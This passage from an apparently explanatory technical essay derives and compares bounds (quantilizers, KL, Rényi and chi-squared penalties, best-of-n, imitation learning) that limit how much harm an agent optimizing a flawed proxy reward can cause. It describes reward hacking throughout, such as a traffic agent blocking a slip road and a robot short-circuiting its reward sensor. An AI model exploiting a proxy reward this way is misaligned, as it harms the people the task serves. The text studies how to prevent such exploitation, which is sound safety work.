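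The Rényi divergences connect these measures. At order α > 1, the divergence is log E_base[(P/B)^α], divided by α − 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* states that it approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P/B as α grows without limit. The divergence never decreases as α rises, so a budget of log 100 is stricter at higher orders. That budget caps the average inside the logarithm at 100^(α − 1). A bad event with probability b under the base distribution and p under the agent's contributes at least b(p/b)^α to that average, so p ≤ (100b)^((α − 1)/α).

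| Budget just large enough for a 0.01-quantilizer | Highest probability of the harmful action | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 100 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10, log 100 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Chi-squared divergence, 99 | 3.1% | 31 |
| KL divergence, log 100 | 46% | 460 |
| Total variation distance, 0.99 | 99% | 990 |

The same paper derives the policy that earns the most proxy reward within a Rényi budget of order α. Unless the budget is loose enough to allow pure maximization, the policy drops every action that scores below some threshold t and multiplies the base probability of the others by (score − t)^(1/(α − 1)), up to rescaling. At α = 2, the weight rises linearly above the threshold. As α grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the weights even out, so in the limit all the surviving actions have the same weight and the agent is a quantilizer. As α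 approaches 1, the weights approach the exponential form of the KL-penalized agent.

### Total variation distance

If costs lie between 0 and M, then

E_agent[c] ≤ E_base[c] + M × (total variation distance)

This bound adds a term to the base's expected harm instead of multiplying it, so a very safe base does little to lower the bound. With M = 1,000, a distance of 0.01 allows an expected harm of 10 even if the base never does harm.

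Cohen and colleagues proved that when an agent maximizes its proxy under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely than under the base are those that are optimal by the proxy. This holds even when the base is the demonstrator's exact policy. Moving a percentage point of probability adds the same amount to the distance whichever action receives it, so the agent moves as much as the limit allows to the top-ranked actions. With a limit of 0.01 and the even spread of scores, the agent takes 1 percentage point from the worst actions and gives it to the single best one. Its average proxy utility rises from 50 to about 51. If the best action is the harmful one, expected cost rises from 0.01 to about 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average proxy utility of 95 and an expected cost of at most 0.1.

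Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence for this reason, and because a finite KL budget never allows an action that the base rules out.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Developers use it widely because it needs no further training. Its ratio cap is n, because it can return an action only if it drew that action at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's base probability.

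*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities, which lead to the same cap. If no two actions tie, best-of-n returns a given action with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that one draw from the base scores no higher than that action and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The action's base probability is F − F⁻. Since Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ is at most n(F − F⁻), the action is at most n times as likely under best-of-n as under the base.

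Beirami and colleagues showed that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base, not its exact value, as earlier papers had stated. If the base gives two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one.

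For n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats. A designer who knew only that figure could conclude that the harmful action's probability is at most 37 per cent, but knowing how the agent chooses lowers that bound to 0.1 per cent.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 have the same ratio cap, but the quantilizer achieves a higher average score. Best-of-100 raises only the very best actions by the full factor of 100, and about 37 per cent of the time it returns an action from outside the top 1 per cent. With the even spread of scores it averages 99.0, against 99.5 for the quantilizer, and a quantilizer could average 99.0 with a cap of about 50. However, best-of-100 needs only 100 draws for each decision, while the approximate quantilizer needed 10,000. By the Rényi formula in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds*, the χ² of best-of-100 is also at most 49, about half the quantilizer's.

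The cap still holds when the rule for choosing among the draws changes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers systems that also screen the draws with a learned safety score, which may be wrong. In that analysis, the danger depends on how often the base produces a given class of outputs and how high the learned reward is within that class. A faulty screen can let through an unsafe answer that the reward model overrates. That answer must still be among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times what it was under the base.

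*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for a class of selection methods with a single strength setting, that true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. This can help designers who can measure true reward choose n, because if true reward rises and then starts to fall as n increases, increasing n further will not make it rise again.

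### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL limit on expected cost assumed a largest possible cost, M. Without that maximum, even a small KL divergence may not limit expected cost at all. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxy scores that are heavy-tailed under the base, meaning that the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They proved that for any such base, a policy can have an average proxy score as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the base is as close to zero as one likes.

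Suppose the base's chance of a score above t is 1/t², so that a score above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. An agent that raises this probability to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average score, with a KL divergence from the base of about 0.0017 nats. If it instead aims for scores above a billion, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, it still adds at least 100, but the divergence is only about 0.0000024 nats. If the base's chance were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of about 100 nats whichever threshold the agent chose.

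If true utility is not heavy-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps average true utility near the base's, so the agent gets an enormous score but does only about as well as the base. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. By the same theorem, if harm is heavy-tailed under the base, as losses in a market crash may be, some policies with almost no KL divergence have arbitrarily large expected harm. A ratio cap still limits expected harm if the base's average harm is finite, and the chi-squared bound does too if the variance is also finite.

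A cap does not make the agent useful, though. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has sufficiently heavier tails than true utility, a quantilizer's average true utility falls back to the base's level as q shrinks towards zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it.

They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal in two of these three tests, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring strings and found one so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. These are small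 models by current standards, and ordinary sampling reveals little about the extreme tail. A much stronger optimizer might also produce a different result.

A designer can remove the problem by capping the reward or changing the penalty. In the example with β = 1, capping scores at 100 returns the probability of the harmful action to 0.1 per cent. For the penalty, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* proves that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, though the bound on that average grows quickly as the tails get heavier.

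Its experiments trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used a second, stronger reward model to stand in for true reward. Because ordinary reward models seemed light-tailed, the experimenters made the tails heavy by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. However, all the runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence is larger at higher orders, so part of the improvement may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

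Theory for KL penalties still mostly assumes light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for agents whose reward estimates have bounded error at each point and leaves heavy-tailed settings to future work.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers can't tell from a limit on harm whether the agent will do better than the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses this by assuming that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, under the base policy. In one of its simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. An agent that maximizes average speed blocks the slip road, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars waiting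 to join it never move.

Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base, and write G for the agent's improvement on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

improvement in true reward ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Here χ² compares occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy produces over time. For a single decision, these are the action probabilities. With r = 0.8 and the even spread of scores, an agent that samples from the top half of the base has a G of 0.87 and a χ² of 1, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.33 standard deviations. For an agent that samples from the top tenth, G is 1.56 and χ² is 9, so the bound falls to −0.30. With a proxy of this quality, the theorem therefore guarantees an improvement under mild selection but not under strong selection.

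A high correlation between proxy and true utility also doesn't rule out rare disasters. In the running example, the correlation is still about 0.994 even if the harmful action has the top proxy score, because that action is so rare under the base distribution.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the same units, their guarantee is

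improvement in true reward ≥ rG − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G²))

For the agent that samples from the top half, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.33 to 0.39. The newer result shows how much a certified policy must gain, but a little algebra shows that both guarantees are positive for exactly the same policies, those with G² above (1 − r²)χ². As with quantilizers, neither guarantee covers an agent that takes actions the base never takes.

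Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on these ideas in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for four of them. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
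| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevented the worst failures. Penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of action probabilities made a large difference in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses add up to very different glucose levels. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered less, except in the gridworld. In the fifth environment, an RLHF task where the action and occupancy distributions coincide, chi-squared scored 16.94, KL 16.81 and the base policy 16.37. Each figure comes from the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which designers outside a simulation could not observe. Chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of weights, which may be the more useful result.

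### When the reward model's average error is known

Developers can often measure a reward model's root-mean-square error, ε, against careful human judgement on answers drawn from the base. The average absolute error on the agent's answers is then at most ε√(1 + χ²), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. At a χ² of 99, this bound is 10ε. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also uses √(1 + χ²) as the factor by which reward-model error is amplified when the policy moves away from the training distribution.

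Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what this implies for choosing among sampled answers. They compared each method with a good policy that designers would like to match, and defined the base's coverage of that policy as C = 1 + χ², with χ² measured from the base to the good policy. A large C means poor coverage, which happens when the base rarely gives the good policy's answers. They proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4.

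Best-of-n can fail to get near this limit. Its guarantee has two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because good answers become more likely to turn up. The second is about ε√n, and it grows because answers that the reward model overrates also become more likely to turn up. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, which makes the guarantee vacuous at the larger n. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the limit for other methods is of order ε.

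Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, which approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. It estimates a threshold from n draws, then accepts each new draw with a probability that rises linearly with its score above the threshold. The number of draws and the strength of the penalty are separate settings, so extra computation cannot push the guarantee below a fixed level. The method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor if designers choose the penalty weight β well, which requires some knowledge of ε and C.

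For rewards between 0 and 1, a chi-squared penalty with weight β also keeps any answer from becoming more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.01, the limit is about 100. A KL penalty with the same weight allows a ratio as large as e^100, which is too large to offer any protection.

In experiments on mathematics and science questions, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-n depended on the reward model. With the weakest reward model and 8,192 draws, best-of-n lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6 per cent relative to the base, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the two strongest, both methods gained 12 to 13 per cent, and best-of-n was marginally ahead. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect that questions marked right or wrong favour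 best-of-n, since their theory predicts that it performs near-optimally on them.

Designers can also shrink the error factor by changing where they measure the error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers an agent trained with a KL penalty of weight β on a substitute for the intended reward. The resulting loss, measured on the penalized objective, is at most

(largest probability ratio × variance of the reward error)/(2β)

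The ratio compares the trained policies with the distribution designers used to check the reward, which need not be the base. The trained policies are those for the intended reward, the substitute reward and every blend of the two. With β = 1, an error variance of 0.01 and a ratio of 100, the limit is 0.5. If designers instead check the kind of answers the trained agent is likely to give, and this lowers the ratio to 4 at the same variance, the limit falls to 0.02. To do this, they have to predict how the trained agent will behave. The ratio is infinite if the agent might take an action that they left out of the checks altogether.

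## How the bounds grow over many steps

A ratio cap of 1/q applies to a single choice, but a trading agent may place thousands of orders. An *episode* is one complete run of a task. Suppose the harm in the running example now applies to a whole episode, so that under the base, one episode in 100,000 ends in a market crash with a hidden cost of 1,000.

### Ratio caps multiply

The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the world's responses. The world responds to an order in the same way whoever places it, so its probabilities cancel when we divide the agent's probability of a sequence by the base's. Only the ratios for the separate actions remain, multiplied together. If the agent quantilizes afresh at each step, none of these ratios exceeds 1/q, so after T steps

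P_agent(sequence) ≤ (1/q)^T × P_base(sequence)

With q = 0.5, the agent discards only the worse half of its options at each step, yet the bound on the probability of a crash doubles every time. The bound reaches 66 per cent after 16 steps and passes 100 per cent at the 17th, where it becomes vacuous. Milder selection only delays this, to step 110 with q = 0.9 and step 1,146 with q = 0.99.

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose the firm's traders buy or sell one share each minute with equal probability, and the market crashes only if they sell in all of the first 17 minutes. The traders have a 1 in 131,072 chance of doing this. If selling always scores slightly better on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 sells every time, and the crash is certain. No single order looks unusual, because the traders sell half the time. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper lists repeated games among the settings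 where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

The bound grows much more slowly if the total harm is the sum of separate harms, one per order, and no order affects later situations. The expected total is then at most 1/q times the base's expected total, for any number of steps. For example, if each of 1,000 unrelated orders has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harm of 1,000, the expected total is 10 under the base and at most 20 with q = 0.5. To rely on this bound, designers have to know that orders that are harmless on their own never combine to cause harm.

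### Quantilizing once, over whole policies

An agent can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing once over whole policies, ranked by expected proxy utility over the full episode, and following the policy it picks to the end. The ratio cap is then 1/q however long the episode lasts. With q = 0.5, the probability of a crash over the whole episode is at most 2 in 100,000.

Quantilizing over whole policies also makes better use of a given cap. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the proxy score at each step is spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the base, independently of the other steps. To keep the overall factor at 100, an agent that quantilizes at every step needs a q of about 0.9954, so it discards only the lowest-scoring 0.46 per cent of its options each time. Its average total score rises from 50,000 to about 50,230. An agent that samples from the top 1 per cent of whole policies has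 the same overall cap and averages about 52,430. This gain is still small because high and low scores largely cancel over a long episode, so whole policies differ little in their totals. The gain would be larger if some traders were consistently better than others.

Whole policies can be hard to sample and rank. It is easy for a language model that writes one answer, because best-of-n sampling already compares complete answers, so its cap of n doesn't depend on their length. An agent in a market can't try all the policies on the real market first, so it has to predict what each would lead to over the whole episode.

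Carey treated the multi-step tasks this way, but ranked recorded runs instead of policies. This can break the cap because a run's score depends partly on luck. Suppose one trading day in 10 opens with an unlucky loss, and after such a loss one trader in 1,000 bets everything to win it back. If the bets pay off, those days may be the only ones with an early loss that still reach the top 1 per cent. A network that imitates the top 1 per cent of days will then bet everything after every early loss, which is one day in 10. The traders did so on one day in 10,000, so a ratio cap of 100 would allow it on at most one day in 100. Ranking policies by their average score over good and bad luck avoids this problem.

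### Total KL divergence

The KL divergence over an episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the agent produces, whereas ratios multiply from step to step. Making the crash certain takes a total of log 100,000, or 11.51 nats. In the 17-sale example, the quantilizer adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, at each step, so its total passes 11.51 nats at the 17th.

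KL per step can therefore be misleading. An average of 0.0115 nats per step looks negligible, but over 1,000 steps it is enough to make the crash certain. The agent could have the same average if it copied the base exactly for 999 steps and used the entire total on one disastrous order. A total limit of 0.0036 nats keeps the probability of a crash to 0.1 per cent, but over 1,000 steps it allows an average of only 0.0000036 nats per step, and less in longer episodes.

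### States with false rewards

Another way to avoid powers of 1/q is to limit which states the agent spends its time in, rather than which sequences of actions it takes. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed reward. The two differ in corrupt states, as when a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower.

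Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any agent's worst-case *regret* is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the truth. The bound holds because for every world, there is another that produces the same observations but replaces each true reward r with 1 − r, and the agent can't tell which of the two it is in.

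Their positive result assumes that at most m of the N states are corrupt. It also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. Finally, good states must be common: for every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. As on their five-by-five grid, the quantilizing agent settles in a random state whose observed reward is at least δ. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify and at most m of them are corrupt, so in the long run

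average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

The subtracted fraction is a ratio-cap bound, because a state drawn uniformly is corrupt with probability m/N, and restricting the draw to the qualifying states multiplies that probability by at most 1/(1 − δ). The best threshold is 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))². Regret per step is then at most about 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt, 0.19 if one in 100 is, and 0.75 if one in four is. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for corruption.

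The bound does not grow with time because the agent randomizes only once. Randomizing at each step can fail badly. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state. An agent that adds some randomness to each action will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while the quantilizing agent picks each of the two states half the time. In the gridworld with two goal tiles, a learner that chose actions by softmax (which favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the best) averaged a true reward of 0.07, while the quantilizing agent averaged 0.50 to 0.62, depending on its threshold.

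These assumptions leave out much of what makes a market crash dangerous. If the agent can always return to an earlier state, nothing it does is permanent. The guarantee also covers an average over unlimited time, so harm during the initial exploration doesn't affect it. Everitt and colleagues' general version still gives a bound when the agent can't earn reward by staying put, but the bound is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

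### Capping the share of time in each state

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, keeps a trusted policy as the base and needs neither free movement nor the option of staying put. The hidden cost depends only on the state, and its average under the base is at most some number η. What matters is the share of time that each policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less by a constant discount factor. As with single actions, the worst case depends only on the largest factor by which the agent raises any share. The agent can therefore guarantee

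average reward − η × (largest ratio of its share of time in a state to the base's share)

Kosoy calls a policy that maximizes this quantity "quantilal". Suppose the base spends 1/100,000 of its time in some state and has an average hidden cost of 0.01. If an agent spends 1/1,000 of its time in that state, and increases its share of time in no other state by a larger factor, its average hidden cost is at most 100 times the base's, or 1. This factor of 100 doesn't depend on how many steps the task lasts.

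An agent can't freely choose what share of its time it spends on each pair of state and action, because the shares also depend on where its actions lead. Kosoy's method therefore treats these shares as unknowns in a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem with linear constraints. The shares must sum to 1, agree with the world's transition probabilities and be zero in any state that the base never visits. The agent uses the solution to work out how often to take each action in each state. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this planning is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

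The method requires designers to know the transition probabilities and the base's share of time in every state. It also requires the state to record everything that matters for harm. In the example of the 17 sales, adding a counter to the state would be enough. But if some unknown pattern of 17 trades might be harmful, the state has to distinguish all 131,072 patterns, and each further trade doubles that number.

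A longer task can also increase the harm done by the base itself. Suppose the traders have a one-in-a-million chance per step of causing a permanent crash, and the discount gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps. The base then spends about a thousandth of its discounted time in the crashed state, which is a thousand times the risk per step.

### Imitation without a proxy

An agent that doesn't optimize a proxy still departs from its demonstrator if it learns from a finite record. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the model errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator reaches, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the chance of at least one error is at most Tε. After an error, the agent may be in a situation the record doesn't cover and incur the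 full cost at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 1 over 10 steps and 100 over 100 steps, which is the largest cost possible.

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that if all we know is the error rate, the bound is tight up to a constant, even in a world with three states. The loss can get that close to the bound when, for example, a car leaves the road and no demonstration shows how to get back.

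Interaction with the demonstrator can reduce the growth to order T. In DAgger, the learner chooses the actions, the demonstrator labels each situation the learner reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on those labels, so it learns what to do after its own errors. The extra cost is then of order μTε, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If recovery is easy, μ stays small as T grows, but if a single error can ruin the rest of the episode, μ may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

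Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests, without interaction. They train with the logarithmic loss, which scores a model by the probability it gives to the demonstrator's whole run, so they can compare entire runs and not just separate steps. The argument is simplest when the demonstrator and all candidate policies are deterministic. Suppose a candidate departs from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction p of runs. It matches all n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, any that match every recorded run therefore likely have p of at most about log|Π|/n. If total cost over a run is at most R, the extra cost is at most about R log|Π|/n, with no explicit dependence on T.

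The table compares the three bounds for a million candidate policies, 1,400 demonstrations, μ = 5, and 1,000 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error term log|Π|/n is then about 0.01. The figures leave out constant factors.

| Method | Limit on extra cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, judged by errors per step | 10,000 (vacuous) | Bounded cost; demonstrator's policy among the candidates |
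| Interactive learning (DAgger) | 50 | The same, plus a demonstrator who labels the learner's own situations, and recoverable errors |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | 10 | Bounded total cost; deterministic demonstrator among the candidates; one set of parameters shared by all steps |

If a policy instead has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the bound for logarithmic loss becomes quadratic again. Human demonstrators also rarely do exactly the same thing twice. For demonstrators who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy must grow with T² in the worst case, although a condition similar to recoverability makes the growth linear. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, which used trained agents rather than people as demonstrators, the imitator's loss as a share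 of the total reward did not increase with the horizon.

Rare disasters remain a problem even when the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. For a crash that does 1,000 units of harm once, the same 1,400 demonstrations limit the extra expected harm to about 10, a thousand times the base's expected harm of 0.01. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.4 million demonstrations.

All three bounds also assume that the environment restarts after each episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a driving agent, which meets this assumption if it gets a new car after every crash but not if it has only one car. The paper's own imitator doesn't need restarts because it asks the demonstrator for help.

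## What errors in a learned base do to the bound

An agent that only imitates adds the harm from its own errors to the harm the demonstrator would do. A quantilizer can multiply the harm from those errors, because it samples from the best-scoring fraction q of its base and so makes those actions up to 1/q times as likely. If the base is a model fitted to a record of the demonstrator's behavior, some of those actions may be ones the demonstrator would hardly ever take.

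### Dividing by q amplifies the error

Write D(a) for the demonstrator's probability of action a and B(a) for the learned base's. The quantilizer samples from the learned base, so its ratio cap holds relative to B:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_B[c]/q

But what designers have reason to trust is the demonstrator's expected cost, E_D[c]. The learned base's expected cost can exceed that by up to M, the highest possible cost, times the total variation distance (TV) between B and D, so

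E_Q[c] ≤ (E_D[c] + M × TV(B, D))/q

In the running example, the demonstrator's expected cost is 0.01 and M is 1,000. A total variation error of 0.001 raises the limit on the learned base's expected cost to 1.01. At q = 0.01, the same error raises the limit on the quantilizer's expected cost from 1 to 101.

The agent can reach this limit. If the whole error falls on the harmful action, the learned base gives that action a probability of 0.00101 instead of 0.00001. If the action also has the top proxy score, the quantilizer takes it 10.1 per cent of the time. The same error spread over thousands of ordinary actions would do no harm. Errors on low-scoring actions have no effect because a quantilizer never takes those actions, but it amplifies errors on high-scoring ones.

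Designers who know the size of the error can partly compensate by selecting less strongly. The table assumes, as before, that proxy utility is spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the base.

| Total variation error | Highest expected cost at q = 0.01 | Best q | Guaranteed true utility at the best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.014 | 98.6 |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 0.02 | 98.0 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 0.047 | 95.3 |
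| 0.001 | 101 | 0.14 | 85.8 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 (vacuous) | 0.45 | 55.3 |

If the error is 0.001 and the designer keeps q at 0.01, the guarantee is about −1.5, slightly worse than leaving the agent switched off. If the error is 0.05, the best choice is pure imitation, which guarantees about zero.

An error of 0.001 is also hard to achieve for long outputs. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of producing a token that the demonstrator would never write there, then 63 per cent of its 1,000-token answers contain at least one such token. The total variation distance over whole answers is therefore at least 0.63, and the bound is vacuous for any q below 0.63.

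Carey mentions a second source of error, which arises because a trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. This error comes after the selection, so it is not divided by q. If the base were exact, an error of 0.001 at this stage would raise the limit only from 1 to 2. But learning directly from the top-scoring runs, as Carey's networks did, can bring back the factor of 1/q, because it leaves only a fraction q of the record to learn from. In Foster and colleagues' bound for deterministic demonstrators, the limit on the imitation error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so learning from 1 per cent of them makes the limit a hundred times as large.

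If the cost has no maximum, even a tiny total variation error in the learned base can make the expected cost arbitrarily large. Suppose the learned base gives a probability of one in a billion to an action that the demonstrator never takes, and that action has a cost of a trillion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make the action 100 times as likely, so its expected cost may be 100,000.

### Overestimates matter and underestimates do not

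Total variation distance counts errors in both directions, but the bound depends only on one. Suppose the learned base never gives an action more than (1 + e) times its true probability:

B(a) ≤ (1 + e) × D(a) for every action a

Then Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q ≤ (1 + e)D(a)/q, and so

E_Q[c] ≤ (1 + e) × E_D[c]/q

With e = 0.5, the limit in the running example rises from 1 to 1.5. The bound no longer depends on the maximum cost M, so it holds even when costs are unlimited, as long as the demonstrator's average cost is finite. The condition only has to hold for harmful actions, but designers who don't know which actions are harmful have to require it for all of them.

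This condition allows the learned base to greatly underestimate the probability of some actions. Suppose a firm's traders fall into two equal groups that never place the same orders, and the learned base copies one group perfectly and omits the other. Its total variation distance from the traders as a whole is 0.5, which makes the earlier bound useless. But no order is more than twice as likely under the learned base as among the traders, so e is 1 and the limit is 2.

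The same condition protects agents with a KL limit, because

KL(agent‖D) ≤ KL(agent‖B) + log(1 + e)

With e = 1, the extra term is 0.69 nats. Cohen and colleagues use the strictest case, e = 0, in which the model never overestimates the demonstrator's probabilities. Every policy within a given KL budget of the model is then within the same budget of the demonstrator. Unless the model is exact, its probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent can ask for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

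A learned base that underestimates the probability of good actions makes the agent less useful. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a person and an AI who can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. The AI can't reproduce the person's method, so its imitation of the person, which serves as the base, usually fills in the grid wrongly. If the imitation gets the grid right one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets it right at most one time in 10,000, although the AI could have solved the puzzle in its own way.

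The true probability of a demonstrator's action also depends on how much information the model has. A very accurate model with all of a trader's information might predict a single order with near certainty, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could restore some variety by averaging the predictions over small changes in the situation, such as listing the options on the trader's screen in a different sequence. They would then have to trust the trader's choices under all those changes.

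### What ordinary training controls

Developers usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. With a long enough record, this amounts to minimizing

KL(D‖B) = Σ D(a) log(D(a)/B(a))

This divergence is an average over what the demonstrator does. An action the demonstrator never takes adds nothing to the sum, however likely the model makes it. Such actions raise the divergence only by leaving less probability for the ones the demonstrator does take. If a model gives them 0.1 per cent of its probability and divides the rest correctly, the divergence is only about 0.001 nats. But if the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, the divergence is infinite.

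Two errors in the running example have very different effects on this objective and on the bound. In the first, the model raises the probability of the harmful action from 0.00001 to 0.00101 and scales down everything else slightly. This adds about 0.00095 nats to the training loss and raises the quantilizer's limit a hundredfold. In the second, the model halves the probability of a harmless order that the traders place 10 per cent of the time and scales up everything else. This adds about 0.021 nats, over twenty times as much, but raises the limit by less than 6 per cent. Training therefore pushes the model much harder to correct the second error.

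A small KL(D‖B) does not protect an agent with a KL limit either. Designers want KL(agent‖D) to be small, and they might hope to get this by keeping the agent close to the model and the model close to the demonstrator. That would work if KL divergence obeyed the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with two outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator never crashes the market, the model puts the probability of a crash at 0.0005, and the agent copies the model exactly. Then:

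- KL(demonstrator‖model) is about 0.0005 nats.
- KL(agent‖model) is zero.
- KL(agent‖demonstrator) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the demonstrator never does.

Making the model's probability of a crash smaller shrinks the first figure but leaves the last one infinite.

If the demonstrator has a small chance of doing harm, errors in the learned base weaken the bound by a finite amount. When the learned base gives the harmful action a probability of 0.00101, a KL budget of 0.0036 nats allows the agent to take it 0.47 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for an exact base. A budget of log 100 allows 75 per cent, compared with 46 per cent. The KL limits weaken by smaller factors than the ratio cap because they either allowed little improvement on the base or were already weak.

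In principle, a low enough training loss would limit the total variation error, because Pinsker's inequality bounds that error by √(KL/2). To guarantee an error below 0.001, designers would need a KL divergence below 0.000002 nats, which would be hard to verify. The average loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour (a measure of its unpredictability), so designers would have to subtract that entropy from the loss, and nobody knows the entropy of human behaviour to six decimal places.

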